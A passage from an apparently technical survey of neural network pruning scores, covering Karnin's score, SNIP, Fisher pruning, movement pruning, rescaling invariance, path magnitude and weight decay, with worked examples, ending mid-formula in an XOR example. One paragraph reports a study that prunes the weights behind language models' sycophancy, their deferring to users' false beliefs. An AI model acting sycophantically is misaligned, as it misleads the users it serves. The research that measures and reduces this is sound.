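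The examples with the largest errors dominate a relevance score computed from squared error, as they dominate the empirical Fisher. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one neuron handled a rule covering 15 cases and another handled a single exception. The network learned the exception last and still had its largest error there, so the exception neuron scored slightly higher in relevance than the rule neuron, 0.033 against 0.029. They therefore trained on squared error but computed relevance from the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the error does. The rule neuron then scored 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17.

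They removed whole neurons but suggested gating single connections in the same way. Karnin (1990) scored single connections, using the history of training instead of a gate. As Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing*, training moves a weight from a starting value w₀ to a final value w_T, and the gradients along the way show how much the loss fell as a result. The weight may never have passed through zero, so Karnin assumes that the loss changes at the same average rate between w_T and zero.

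Under plain gradient descent each step is Δw = −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the weight's entry in the gradient. One step therefore lowers the loss by about −gΔw = (Δw)²/η, and the score is

s = Σ (Δw)²/η × w_T/(w_T − w₀)

The sum is the fall in loss due to this weight. The fraction rescales that fall from the distance the weight traveled to the weight's distance from zero.

For a single weight with loss ½(w − 1)², the score depends heavily on where training starts. Training ends at w = 1, where removing the weight would raise the loss by 0.5. With small steps, a start at 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a start at 0.5 gives 0.25. A start at 2 gives −0.5, as if removing the weight would lower the loss. The score is negative because the loss fell as w moved from 2 to 1, and the score extrapolates that fall to w = 0.

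The fraction is also undefined when a weight ends training at its initial value. Thimm and Fiesler (1997), in *Pruning of Neural Networks*, encountered this and set the score to zero. They tested five scores on high-order perceptrons, small networks that also take products of their inputs. Removing the smallest weights produced smaller networks than either Karnin's score or skeletonization. The comparison may have favored magnitude, though. When pruning by magnitude, they added each removed weight's average contribution to the receiving neuron as a constant, and they describe no such correction for the other two scores.

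### SNIP puts a switch on every connection

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, gate every connection and prune before training starts. They replace each weight wⱼ with cⱼwⱼ, where the switch cⱼ is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is gone. Instead of testing each removal, they let cⱼ take values between 0 and 1 and differentiate. The loss depends on cⱼ only through the product cⱼwⱼ, so the chain rule gives, at cⱼ = 1,

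∂L/∂cⱼ = wⱼ × ∂L/∂wⱼ

The SNIP score of a connection is |w · ∂L/∂w| divided by the sum of these values over all connections. The division does not affect the ranking. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all connections. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues computed the scores from a single batch of 100 or 128 examples.

In the cancelling network stopped at w₃ = 0.4, the gradient is 0 for w₁ and w₂ and −10 for w₃. The SNIP scores, before division by their total, are 0, 0 and 4. SNIP therefore removes the cancelling pair, whereas magnitude pruning removes w₃. The score of 4 equals the slope term that OBD omits, and is only a third of the actual increase in loss from removing w₃. SNIP's choice works here because it removes both weights in the pair. Removing w₁ alone would raise the loss by 2, despite its score of 0.

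SNIP drops the sign of the derivative. With the sign kept, the predicted change in loss from removing a weight is −w · ∂L/∂w, and pruning would start with the weights whose removal seems to lower the loss. These predictions can be badly wrong. For example, if training overshoots to w₃ = 0.6, the gradient is +10 and the linear approximation gives a decrease in loss of 6 from removing w₃, but removing it actually increases the loss by 12.

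Lee and colleagues give a different reason for using absolute values in untrained networks. They argue that the loss before training is a poor guide to the loss afterwards, but a large derivative of either sign means that the connection has a strong effect, so it should be kept for training. On this view, the score no longer estimates how much removing the connection would increase the trained network's loss. Absolute values seem to help in trained networks too. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) got better accuracy from the absolute change in loss than from the signed change.

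The sign of a score is useful for removing a particular behavior. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) searched language models for weights that support deferring to a user's false beliefs. It kept the sign when scoring that behavior and used absolute values for the behavior to be preserved. Removing a tiny set of weights made the models much less deferential and left their other abilities largely intact, but it also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A high score for one behavior therefore did not mean that a weight served only that behavior.

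### Repairing the score at a minimum

At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight, so every SNIP score computed from the full training data is also zero. If the scores still rank the weights, the ranking comes from incomplete training or the choice of batch.

Single examples can still have large gradients that cancel in the average. Suppose the targets in the cancelling network contain noise, so that the right answer is half of x₃ plus or minus 1, at random. The best value of w₃ is still 0.5, but every prediction is now off by 1. Each example's gradient is its error times the input, which gives the following products of weight and gradient:

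| Weight | Product on single examples | Average | Average absolute value | Half the average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 2 | 2 or −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| w₂ = −2 | 2 or −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| w₃ = 0.5 | 5 or −5 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |

The last column contains the OBD scores. In general, half the average square of the weight times its gradient is ½w² times the average squared gradient, which is the OBD formula with the empirical Fisher in place of the curvature. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) derive the score this way in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*. The score matches OBD exactly here because every error has size 1.

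Averaging absolute values usually gives a similar ranking to averaging squares. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, who multiply gradients by a neuron's output instead of a weight, note that if the product is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Its average square is σ², so both averages give the same ranking in this case.

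In practice the averaging often happens in two stages. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, average the gradient over a batch, multiply it by the weight, square the result and then average over batches. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and variance σ² across examples, and each batch has B independent examples, the expected score is

w²(μ² + σ²/B)

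With one example per batch, this score is the Fisher form. With very large batches, it approaches the square of the SNIP score. At a minimum of the loss, the mean gradient μ is zero, so changing the batch size rescales all scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. Before training reaches a minimum, the batch size affects which weights are removed.

Summing before squaring causes the same problem for groups of weights. One can score a filter by squaring the sum of its weight-gradient products or by summing their squares. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues found that, for large groups, the squared sum correlated very poorly with the measured effect of removing the filter, which they attribute to average gradients approaching zero.

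Researchers disagree about whether to add the gradient term back to a second-order score. Theis and colleagues found that it made pruning worse. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that it significantly improved results in convolutional networks, where gradients were rarely zero. The results may differ because the networks were at different distances from a minimum when they were pruned.

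*NIRVANA* (2025), a method for language models, differentiates the model's output instead of the loss, whose gradient vanishes at a minimum while the output's need not. For a linear neuron, the product of weight and gradient is then the weight times its input, much as in Wanda. *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization* (Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues, 2025) applies Fisher information to untrained networks, with a score that builds on both OBD and SNIP.

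### Movement pruning

In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) prune a pretrained language model while fine-tuning it for a specific task. They observe that fine-tuned weights stay close to their pretrained values, so magnitude pruning would select nearly the same weights before fine-tuning as after it. Their method gives each weight a trainable score, S, and keeps the weights with the highest scores.

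A neuron then computes a = Σ wₖmₖxₖ, where the mask entry mₖ is 1 if the weight's score is in the top v% and 0 otherwise. Ordinary gradient descent cannot train the scores, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes the mask. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere. The straight-through estimator gets around this by applying the mask normally in the forward pass and pretending in the backward pass that mₖ equals Sₖ. This gives

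∂L/∂Sₖ ≈ ∂L/∂a × wₖxₖ

For a weight that the mask keeps, ∂L/∂wₖ is ∂L/∂a × xₖ, so the right-hand side is wₖ · ∂L/∂wₖ, the derivative from SNIP. Gradient descent with step size α subtracts α times this value at every step. Starting from zero, the score becomes

S = −α Σ (∂L/∂w) w

with the sum running over training steps. Each term is also what skeletonization would compute for a single connection. Mozer and Smolensky average the recent values, whereas movement pruning adds up all of them.

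A term in the movement score is positive when the weight and its gradient have opposite signs, which means gradient descent pushes the weight away from zero. The score falls when gradient descent pushes the weight toward zero.

Once the mask removes a weight, the weight's gradient is zero and its value stops changing. Its score continues to change because the straight-through formula does not contain the mask. These updates estimate whether restoring the connection would lower the loss, so a removed weight can return.

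Movement pruning, unlike SNIP, needs the sign of each score. Sanh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the training loss falls whenever one connection overtakes another in the ranking and replaces it. This result doesn't hold with absolute scores, because a connection that training has steadily weakened could rank near the top. The proof uses a linear approximation of the loss and relies on a small learning rate to keep the changes small. But switching a connection on changes the neuron's sum by that connection's full contribution, wₖxₖ, however small the learning rate, so the result is best read as a reason to expect improvement rather than a guarantee.

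The method has two versions. Hard movement pruning sets the share of weights to keep and lowers it on a schedule that cuts quickly at first. Excluding the warm-up and cool-down periods, seven-eighths of the cut is complete halfway through. Soft movement pruning keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed threshold and adds a penalty to the loss that pushes all scores down. The strength of the penalty controls the final sparsity indirectly, and each layer can keep a different share of its weights. Because the sigmoid σ is steepest at zero, the penalty, λ Σ σ(S), pushes hardest on scores near zero and barely affects those far from it.

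L0 regularization, an earlier method, also trains a score for each weight, but it draws the mask at random, with values from 0 to 1, and penalizes the expected number of weights kept. Its update from the training loss is

∂L/∂Sₖ = ∂L/∂a × wₖxₖ × f

The factor f is zero when the drawn mask value is cut off at 0 or 1. In L0 regularization, the training loss therefore updates a score only while its connection is partly on, whereas in movement pruning it updates the score at every step. Sanh and colleagues found that movement pruning beat magnitude pruning on the language model BERT at high sparsity but not at low sparsity. Both learned-mask methods require fine-tuning, and *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) notes that the resources this takes have shifted work on large language models toward scores computed from a small sample of text.

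### What the movement score adds up to

Under gradient descent with very small steps and no masking, a weight changes at the rate dw/dt = −∂L/∂w. By the chain rule,

d(½w²)/dt = w × dw/dt = −w · ∂L/∂w

The right-hand side is what the movement score accumulates. Summed over training, it gives

S = (α/η) × ½(w_T² − w₀²)

where η is the learning rate for the weights. The intermediate path drops out, and only the starting and final values matter. Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, use the same derivative to connect magnitude with first-order scores like SNIP's. Magnitude ranks weights by where they are, SNIP by how fast ½w² is changing, and movement pruning by how much it has changed since the start.

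The table applies the formula to four weights, with α = η. It includes a score from *Towards Network Simplification for Low-Cost Devices by Removing Synapses* (Bulín, Šmídl and Švec, 2018). This score is the distance between a weight's initial and final values.

| Path of the weight | Final size | Distance moved | Movement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.225 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.019 |
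| 1 to 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If only one of the first two weights can stay, magnitude pruning keeps the one that fell to 0.6, while movement pruning keeps the one that rose to 0.2. Movement scores still depend on size, though. The weight that went from 1 to 1.05 moved least but scores highest, because for small moves the score is roughly the starting weight times its change. The last weight scores 0, even though it moved furthest and reversed its effect on the neuron.

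When a network is trained from scratch, its weights usually start near zero, so w₀² is negligible and the movement score is proportional to w_T². Movement and magnitude then rank the weights identically. Lubana and Dick scored filters in image classifiers by size and by distance from their initial values, and found an average correlation of 0.994 between the two scores. The two rankings can differ substantially only when the starting weights are large, as they are in a pretrained model.

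The identity also shows that a movement score can be a poor estimate of how much removing a weight raises the loss. Suppose fine-tuning has converged, and the first two weights in the table have the same curvature and do not interact. Removing the weight at 0.6 then raises the loss nine times as much as removing the weight at 0.2, since 0.6² is nine times 0.2². Movement pruning still removes the weight at 0.6 because, like Karnin's score for the weight that fell from 2 to 1, it treats a weight that shrank as one that is heading toward zero. That is a reasonable guess if fine-tuning stopped early, but wrong if the task needs the weight at its smaller value. The surviving connections are therefore better evidence of what fine-tuning strengthened than of everything the model uses.

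### Where the identity breaks down

Because real training takes steps of finite size, each step changes ½w² by −ηgw + ½η²g², but the score includes only the first term. If a weight falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in three equal steps, its score is −0.24, while ½w² changes by −0.225. The score is always lower than the change in ½w² by half the sum of the squared steps. If a weight goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and back in two steps, its score falls by 0.01 despite no net change, so noisy training lowers the scores of weights that fluctuate.

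Momentum adds part of each previous step to the next one, so a weight can keep growing for a while after its gradient has changed sign. During that time, its score falls as its size rises. Reed and Marks give a similar warning about Karnin's score. With momentum, the shortcut (Δw)²/η no longer holds, and the sum must use each recorded gradient times the change in the weight.

Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients. Two weights can therefore follow the same path even if one has gradients of about 1 and the other about 0.01, but their movement scores will differ by a factor of about 100. If Adam also trains the scores, it rescales their steps too. A score then depends mostly on how consistently training pushes the weight away from zero, and much less on how far the weight moves.

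Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can make movement scores depend on magnitude. If decay at rate λ exactly balances the gradient, the weight stays constant and ∂L/∂w = −λw. A score that uses only the gradient of the loss still grows by an amount proportional to λw² at every step, so large stationary weights get high scores.

A weight removed by masking is frozen, so its square cannot change, but its score can still rise or fall at every step. The scores used to decide whether removed weights return therefore do not measure movement.

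## Mathematical results on when weight size misleads

Magnitude pruning ranks weights correctly if the loss has the same curvature with respect to every weight and the weights do not interact. Those conditions are hard to check in a large network. But even without measuring anything, we know that many different sets of weights can give exactly the same network function, and that magnitude pruning can remove a different connection depending on which set the network has.

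### One neuron written in two ways

ReLU, the nonlinear step that replaces negative sums with zero, makes this easy to see. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights 2 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1:

output = 1 × max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂)

Multiplying both incoming weights by 4 makes the sum four times as large without changing its sign. The neuron is active on the same inputs as before, at four times the value. Dividing the outgoing weight by 4 then restores the original output for every input:

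output = 0.25 × max(0, 8x₁ + 2x₂)

The same rescaling works at any hidden neuron and with any positive factor, as long as the factor multiplies the neuron's bias (a constant added to its sum) along with the incoming weights. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons therefore has 1,000 factors that can be changed freely without affecting its predictions.

To calculate how much each removal increases the loss, suppose each input is either 0 or 1, giving four training examples, and the network fits them perfectly. The loss is half the average squared error.

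| Weight | Size before | Size after | Curvature before | Curvature after | Rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, from x₁ | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 1 |
| Incoming, from x₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |
| Outgoing | 1 | 0.25 | 2.625 | 42 | 1.3125 |

In the original version, magnitude pruning removes the weight from x₂, the choice that raises the loss least. In the rescaled version, it removes the outgoing weight, which stops the neuron from affecting the output and raises the loss 21 times as much.

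Large weights can also be useless. *Data-dependent Pruning to find the Winning Lottery Ticket* (2020) gives the example of a ReLU neuron that never activates, whose weights contribute nothing, whatever their size. Scores for whole neurons can have the same defect as magnitude. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder neurons scored by the variance of their output. Multiplying that variance by the sum of the squared outgoing weights removes the problem, because the effects of rescaling on the two factors cancel.

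### Why loss-based scores do not change

Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each weight's factor, which is 4, 4 and 1/4 in the example. The rescaled weights are w′ = Dw. Since L(w) = L(Dw) for every w, differentiating once and then twice gives

gₖ′ = gₖ/dₖ and Hᵢⱼ′ = Hᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ)

where dₖ is the factor for weight k. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use these identities to prove that Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) scores do not change, having found no earlier proof. The factors cancel because a weight enters the score squared:

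½Hₖₖ′(wₖ′)² = ½(Hₖₖ/dₖ²)(dₖ²wₖ²) = ½Hₖₖwₖ²

For weight times gradient, the product behind SNIP, the cancellation is even shorter:

wₖ′gₖ′ = dₖwₖ × gₖ/dₖ = wₖgₖ

Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) minimizes ½δᵀHδ over all changes δ with δₖ = −wₖ. If δ meets this condition in the original network, Dδ meets it in the rescaled one, and the estimated cost is the same:

(Dδ)ᵀH′(Dδ) = δᵀHδ

Every candidate adjustment in one network thus corresponds to an adjustment in the other that changes the loss by the same amount, so the two minima are equal. When the Hessian is invertible, the formula also gives equal values, because [H⁻¹]ₖₖ and wₖ² are both multiplied by dₖ².

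This invariance is less useful for OBS than it seems. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that, because of rescaling symmetry, the Hessian at a minimum must be flat in the direction that raises a neuron's incoming weights and lowers its outgoing ones in proportion to their sizes. In the example, that direction is (2, 0.5, −1). Moving backwards along it takes both incoming weights to 0 and the outgoing weight to 2. The quadratic model predicts no rise in loss, although the neuron is then dead. Moving forwards removes the outgoing weight, again with no predicted rise in loss. All three exact OBS scores are therefore 0 in both versions of the neuron.

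This is the same failure as in the chain a·b·x, and it affects every hidden ReLU neuron at a minimum of the loss. The small constant α that OBS adds to the Hessian's diagonal makes the scores positive, but it also makes them depend on scale. All three weights score very close to 2.6α before the rescaling and 34α after it. Moving along the flat direction requires changing weights in two layers, so methods that invert a separate block for each layer avoid it, but the constant still prevents exact invariance.

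Approximating the Hessian's diagonal can also make OBD lose its invariance to rescaling. Gonon and colleagues estimate the diagonal by multiplying the Hessian by one random vector of plus and minus ones. This estimate includes off-diagonal entries, whose rescaling factors do not cancel, and it was not invariant in any of their experiments.

Movement scores have a different weakness. Each term is a weight times its gradient, so it is the same for two equivalent networks at the same moment. But Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) point out in *Path-conditioned training* that the networks do not stay equivalent during training. In the example, rescaling makes the incoming weights four times as large and their gradients a quarter as large, so one step of gradient descent changes these weights by a sixteenth of the original percentage. The same step changes the outgoing weight by 16 times the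 original percentage.

### The scale of the inputs

A weight's size depends on the units of its input, as with x₃ in the cancelling network. A weight of 0.2 on an input with a standard deviation of 10 contributes twice as much to the neuron's output as a weight of 1 on an input with a standard deviation of 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and the neuron is linear and fully trained, removing the first weight raises half the squared error by 2, and removing the second raises it by 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight, while pruning by Wanda's score, which *Beyond Size* (2023) defines as the weight's size times the norm of its input, would remove the second.

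Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning*, prove a general version for linear models. They multiply each input by its own nonzero factor and leave the target outputs unchanged. Their Lemma 3.1 assumes a squared-error loss, an invertible input covariance matrix, and weights that minimize the average loss over the whole data distribution rather than over a finite sample. Under these assumptions, the factors affect the weights' magnitudes but not the increase in loss from removing a group of weights or the sum of the group's OBD scores. If the inputs are also uncorrelated, the increase in loss equals that sum.

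The same holds for a finite training set if it has at least as many examples as weights and the input matrix has full rank. The best solution is then unique, and rescaling an input just changes the units of its weight.

### More weights than examples

With fewer examples than weights, many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the scale of the inputs affects which one that is. For example, if a single training example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the right answer is 1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the first input is rescaled to 3, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1. The first weight is smaller, but it now supplies 0.9 of the answer instead of 0.5, so rescaling has changed the function the model learns.

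Li and colleagues analyze this for independent, normally distributed inputs and right answers that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. Suppose input i has been scaled by sᵢ. On average, the model learns the following share of that input's true contribution:

Ksᵢ²/(1 + Ksᵢ²)

K is set so that the shares add up to the number of training examples. Each trained weight is its share times the true coefficient, divided by sᵢ. A larger scale always raises the share, but it raises the weight only while Ksᵢ² is below 1. Beyond that point, the weight shrinks as its contribution grows.

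In their simulations, the model had 1,000 weights and 600 examples, and they rescaled only the 100 inputs with the largest true coefficients. Their formulas give these averages:

| Scale of the important inputs | Share of their contribution learned | Their trained weight, relative to the unscaled true coefficient | Both figures for the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
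| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

At a scale of 5, the model learned the important inputs almost perfectly, but their weights were only about a third as large as at a scale of 1. Magnitude pruning failed badly when it could keep only a few weights, because it discarded the ones on the important inputs. At every sparsity, OBD did much better than it had at a scale of 1.

At a scale of 0.5, both methods did worse than at 1, and OBD did worse than magnitude. The table suggests this happened because the model had learned less than half as much of the important inputs' contribution, even though their weights stayed roughly right relative to the others. OBD measures what the model has learned, so it underrated inputs that matter on new data. A score can therefore reflect the trained model accurately and still be a poor guide to which weights to keep for test accuracy.

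Li and colleagues do not fully prove their formulas for pruned models, because cutting weights off at a threshold is discontinuous, but the formulas' predictions closely matched the simulations.

### Two layers competing to learn

The same paper extends the argument to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues multiply the first layer's starting weights by r and divide the second layer's by r, so every version initially computes the same function. This multiplies the first layer's initial squared weights by r² and divides its initial curvatures by r². The opposite happens in the second layer, and the initial OBD scores don't change in either layer.

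They then trained these networks, each with 1,024 hidden neurons, to classify handwritten digits. The weights of such wide networks move little during training, so their final sizes were close to their starting sizes. Setting a whole layer to zero would disable any of the networks, so Li and colleagues measured a layer's importance by resetting it to its starting values and recording the rise in loss. As r increased, the first layer became less important even though its weights grew, and the second became more important even though its weights shrank.

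Their explanation is a theorem that they call "Larger Hessian Wins More". It assumes that:

- the training loss can reach zero;
- for each layer, the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the loss, so that training this layer alone would bring the loss to zero;
- each layer's gradient changes no faster than L times the change in that layer's weights;
- the learning rate is at most 1 divided by the sum of the layers' L values.

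Let κ be one layer's L divided by the sum of all the layers' μ values. After training, resetting that layer to its initial values raises the loss by at most 8κ² times the initial loss. For r above 1, the first layer's κ falls roughly as 1/r⁴, so doubling r shrinks the bound about 256-fold. Intuitively, under gradient descent, the fall in loss due to a layer is proportional to its squared gradient. Rescaling divides the squared gradient by r² in the first layer and multiplies it by r² in the second.

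The bound is informative only when κ is well below 1. It also compares whole layers with their starting values, so it does not prove that setting any single small weight to zero would do much harm. The paper's pruning experiment gives more direct evidence. Li and colleagues pruned the trained networks and retrained the surviving weights from their starting values. Magnitude pruning performed about as well as OBD only near r = 1, where the two layers had weights of similar size. It removed the entire second layer for large r and the entire first layer for small r. OBD's results were stable across the whole range. Pruning each layer separately would have prevented magnitude pruning from removing a whole layer.

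### Path magnitude

OBD avoids the rescaling problem by using training data and second derivatives, while Gonon and colleagues avoid it using only the weights. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. A weight's path magnitude is the sum of the absolute values of these products over all paths that contain the weight. If the network has biases, paths can also start at a neuron's bias.

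The neuron with incoming weights 2 and 0.5 has two paths, with products 2 × 1 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The incoming weights score 2 and 0.5, and the outgoing weight scores 2.5 because it lies on both paths. After the rescaling, the products are 8 × 0.25 = 2 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the scores stay the same. The same cancellation happens in deeper networks, since any path through a hidden neuron uses one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights.

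ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, has on the order of 10⁵³ paths, according to Lebeurrier and colleagues. Fortunately the scores do not require listing them. Replacing every weight with its absolute value and feeding in ones gives the sum over all paths in a single forward pass (with a small change to layers that select a maximum). One backward pass then gives every score at once:

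path magnitude of wₖ = wₖ × ∂P/∂wₖ

where P is that sum. This is SNIP's product with P in place of the loss. Computing it for ResNet-18 took 32 milliseconds, against 3 for magnitude and 51 to 155 for an approximate OBD score.

The scores also limit how much pruning can change the outputs. For any input, removing a set of weights causes a total change across all outputs of at most the sum of those weights' path magnitudes, multiplied by the largest absolute input value or by 1, whichever is greater.

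Gonon and colleagues tested the score on ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They pruned in one step, reset the surviving weights to the values they had after the fifth epoch (pass through the training data) and retrained. In some runs, they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, multiplying channels by 1, 128 or 4,096 and dividing the next layer's weights by the same factor. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 67.7%.

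| Weights removed | Path magnitude, with or without rescaling | Magnitude | Magnitude after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Retraining used the early weights in every case, so the collapse in the last column came entirely from the choice of mask. Rescaling can therefore ruin magnitude pruning, but factors of 128 and 4,096 are far more extreme than ordinary training is likely to produce. When the network was trained in the usual way and not rescaled, magnitude pruning was slightly ahead at every sparsity.

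Path magnitude does not solve the other problems with weight size. In a single linear neuron, every path is one weight long, so the score is the weight's absolute value. Path magnitude would therefore remove w₃ from the cancelling network, as magnitude pruning does. It also ignores the data, so a neuron that never activates can score highly.

### How weight decay helps magnitude

The networks in the ImageNet experiment were trained with weight decay, which may explain why magnitude did so well there. With plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding (λ/2)Σwₖ² to the loss, where λ is the strength of the decay. When training settles, decay balances the gradient g of the original loss, just as it did for the stationary weights in movement pruning:

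gₖ = −λwₖ, so |wₖgₖ| = λwₖ²

When the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, ranking weights by the product of weight and gradient is the same as ranking them by size, provided the gradient is that of the loss without the penalty. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* and offer it as a principled reason why magnitude pruning works.

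Weight decay also shrinks weights that barely affect the training error. *Rethinking Weight Decay For Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2020) gives the usual intuition that decay outweighs the error's gradient on these weights. In the cancelling network, the loss does not change if w₁ and w₂ shrink together, so decay takes w₁ from 2 to 0 and w₂ from −2 to 0. It barely moves w₃, whose curvature is 100. Magnitude pruning then correctly removes w₁ and w₂. Decay likewise shrinks the weights of a neuron that never activates.

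Weight decay determines which rescaled version of a neuron has the lowest total cost. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged but changes the penalty, which is smallest when the squared incoming weights and the squared outgoing weights have the same sum. For the neuron with weights 2, 0.5 and 1, this gives incoming weights of about 1.39 and 0.35 and an outgoing weight of 1.44. The weights now have the same order by size as by removal cost. When a balanced neuron has a single outgoing weight, that weight is at least as large as any incoming one, so magnitude pruning cannot single it out as the smallest.

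Reaching this balance takes time. Kunin and colleagues show that without weight decay, and with very small steps, the difference between the two totals never changes. Weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially, but at a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, halving it takes about 35,000 steps. Finite steps add another term, which can increase the imbalance. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the difference fell smoothly to zero only when decay was strong enough to dominate that term.

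In *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier with weight decay of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 and pruned it without retraining. Stronger decay substantially improved magnitude pruning, though they note that it usually lowers the accuracy of the unpruned network. Decay may be less helpful when pruning alternates with retraining. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) found that ResNet-20 trained without decay stayed accurate to higher sparsity but was slightly less accurate at low sparsity. The paper's explanation is that surviving weights grow from round to round, and decay counteracts this growth.

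### Where the weight-decay argument stops

Two scores can agree and both be wrong. At a stationary point with weight decay, the quadratic model gives the rise in the original loss from removing one weight as

λwₖ² + ½Hₖₖwₖ²

Good and colleagues' argument covers only the λwₖ² term. The curvature term is larger whenever Hₖₖ exceeds 2λ, and λ is usually very small. With λ = 0.0005, the value they used for their larger networks, removing a weight of 0.1 with curvature 1 raises the loss by about 0.005, while removing a weight of 0.2 with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.00022. Pruning by magnitude or by the product of weight and gradient would remove the smaller weight, which raises the loss about 23 times as much.

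Weight decay doesn't remove interactions either, and it can create duplicates. In the duplicated network, setting w₁ and w₂ to 4 and 0 would produce the same output as 2 and 2, but the squares would add up to 16 instead of 8, so decay keeps both copies. Magnitude pruning still removes w₃ first, although w₃ is the only weight that retraining cannot replace.

The argument also requires training to have converged. Before that, the gradient need not equal −λw, and the rankings can differ. Some weights never satisfy this equality. Batch normalization, which many image classifiers use, rescales each neuron's sum to a standard size, so multiplying all of the neuron's incoming weights by the same number doesn't change its output. Kunin and colleagues show that the products wₖgₖ for that neuron (including its bias) must then add up to zero. If every gradient were −λwₖ, the products would add up to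 −λ times the sum of the squared weights, which is zero only if all the weights are zero. In practice, the weights settle at a size where the shrinkage from weight decay balances the growth from finite gradient steps.

Adam breaks the link in another way. Its common variant AdamW shrinks the weights separately from its rescaled gradient steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, explain that this separation makes no difference under plain gradient descent, but that it means AdamW does not minimize the loss plus a squared penalty. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analyze the case where each step uses all the training data. They prove that if the learning rate never increases and its sum over all steps is infinite, any point to which AdamW converges satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the original loss with every weight kept between −1/λ and 1/λ.

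With a decay of 0.1, that limit is 10. A weight inside the limit has a gradient of zero at such a point, whatever its size. The product of the weight and its gradient is then 0 instead of λw², so the argument does not justify trusting magnitude in a network trained with AdamW.

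## Small networks whose correct structure is known

In most networks, nobody knows which connections the task needs, so we can't check a pruning method's choice against a correct mask. A few small tasks are exceptions. For some, we can work out by hand which weights are indispensable. For others, researchers generated the data from a known rule, planted a known network inside a larger one, or worked out the algorithm the trained network uses.

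### Removing one weight from an XOR network

XOR, or "exclusive or", equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron until it had zero error on all four input combinations. It has nine weights: four from the inputs to the hidden neurons, two from the hidden neurons to the output, and three biases. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) and Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) each removed a different weight:

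| Method | Weight removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Bias of the output neuron | Error stays above zero, even after retraining |
| OBD | Connection from the second input to the second hidden neuron | Error stays above zero, even after retraining |
| OBS | Bias of the second hidden neuron | Zero error once OBS has adjusted the other weights, without retraining |

After OBD's deletion, no amount of retraining could have made the network compute XOR. In XOR, raising the second input from 0 to 1 must raise the output when the first input is 0 and lower it when the first input is 1. Once the second hidden neuron no longer receives the second input, that input can reach the output only through the first hidden neuron. The usual activation functions never decrease when their input increases, so raising the second input can only move the output in the same direction whether the first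 input is 0 or 1.

The same argument applies to all four connections from the inputs. Removing either connection to the output leaves only one working hidden neuron, which has the same limitation. Of the nine weights, only the three biases are candidates for removal.

Magnitude pruning did remove a bias, so its failure needs a different explanation. XOR has solutions without an output bias. For example, suppose every neuron applies the sigmoid σ, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and the output is

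σ(20σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10) − 40σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5))

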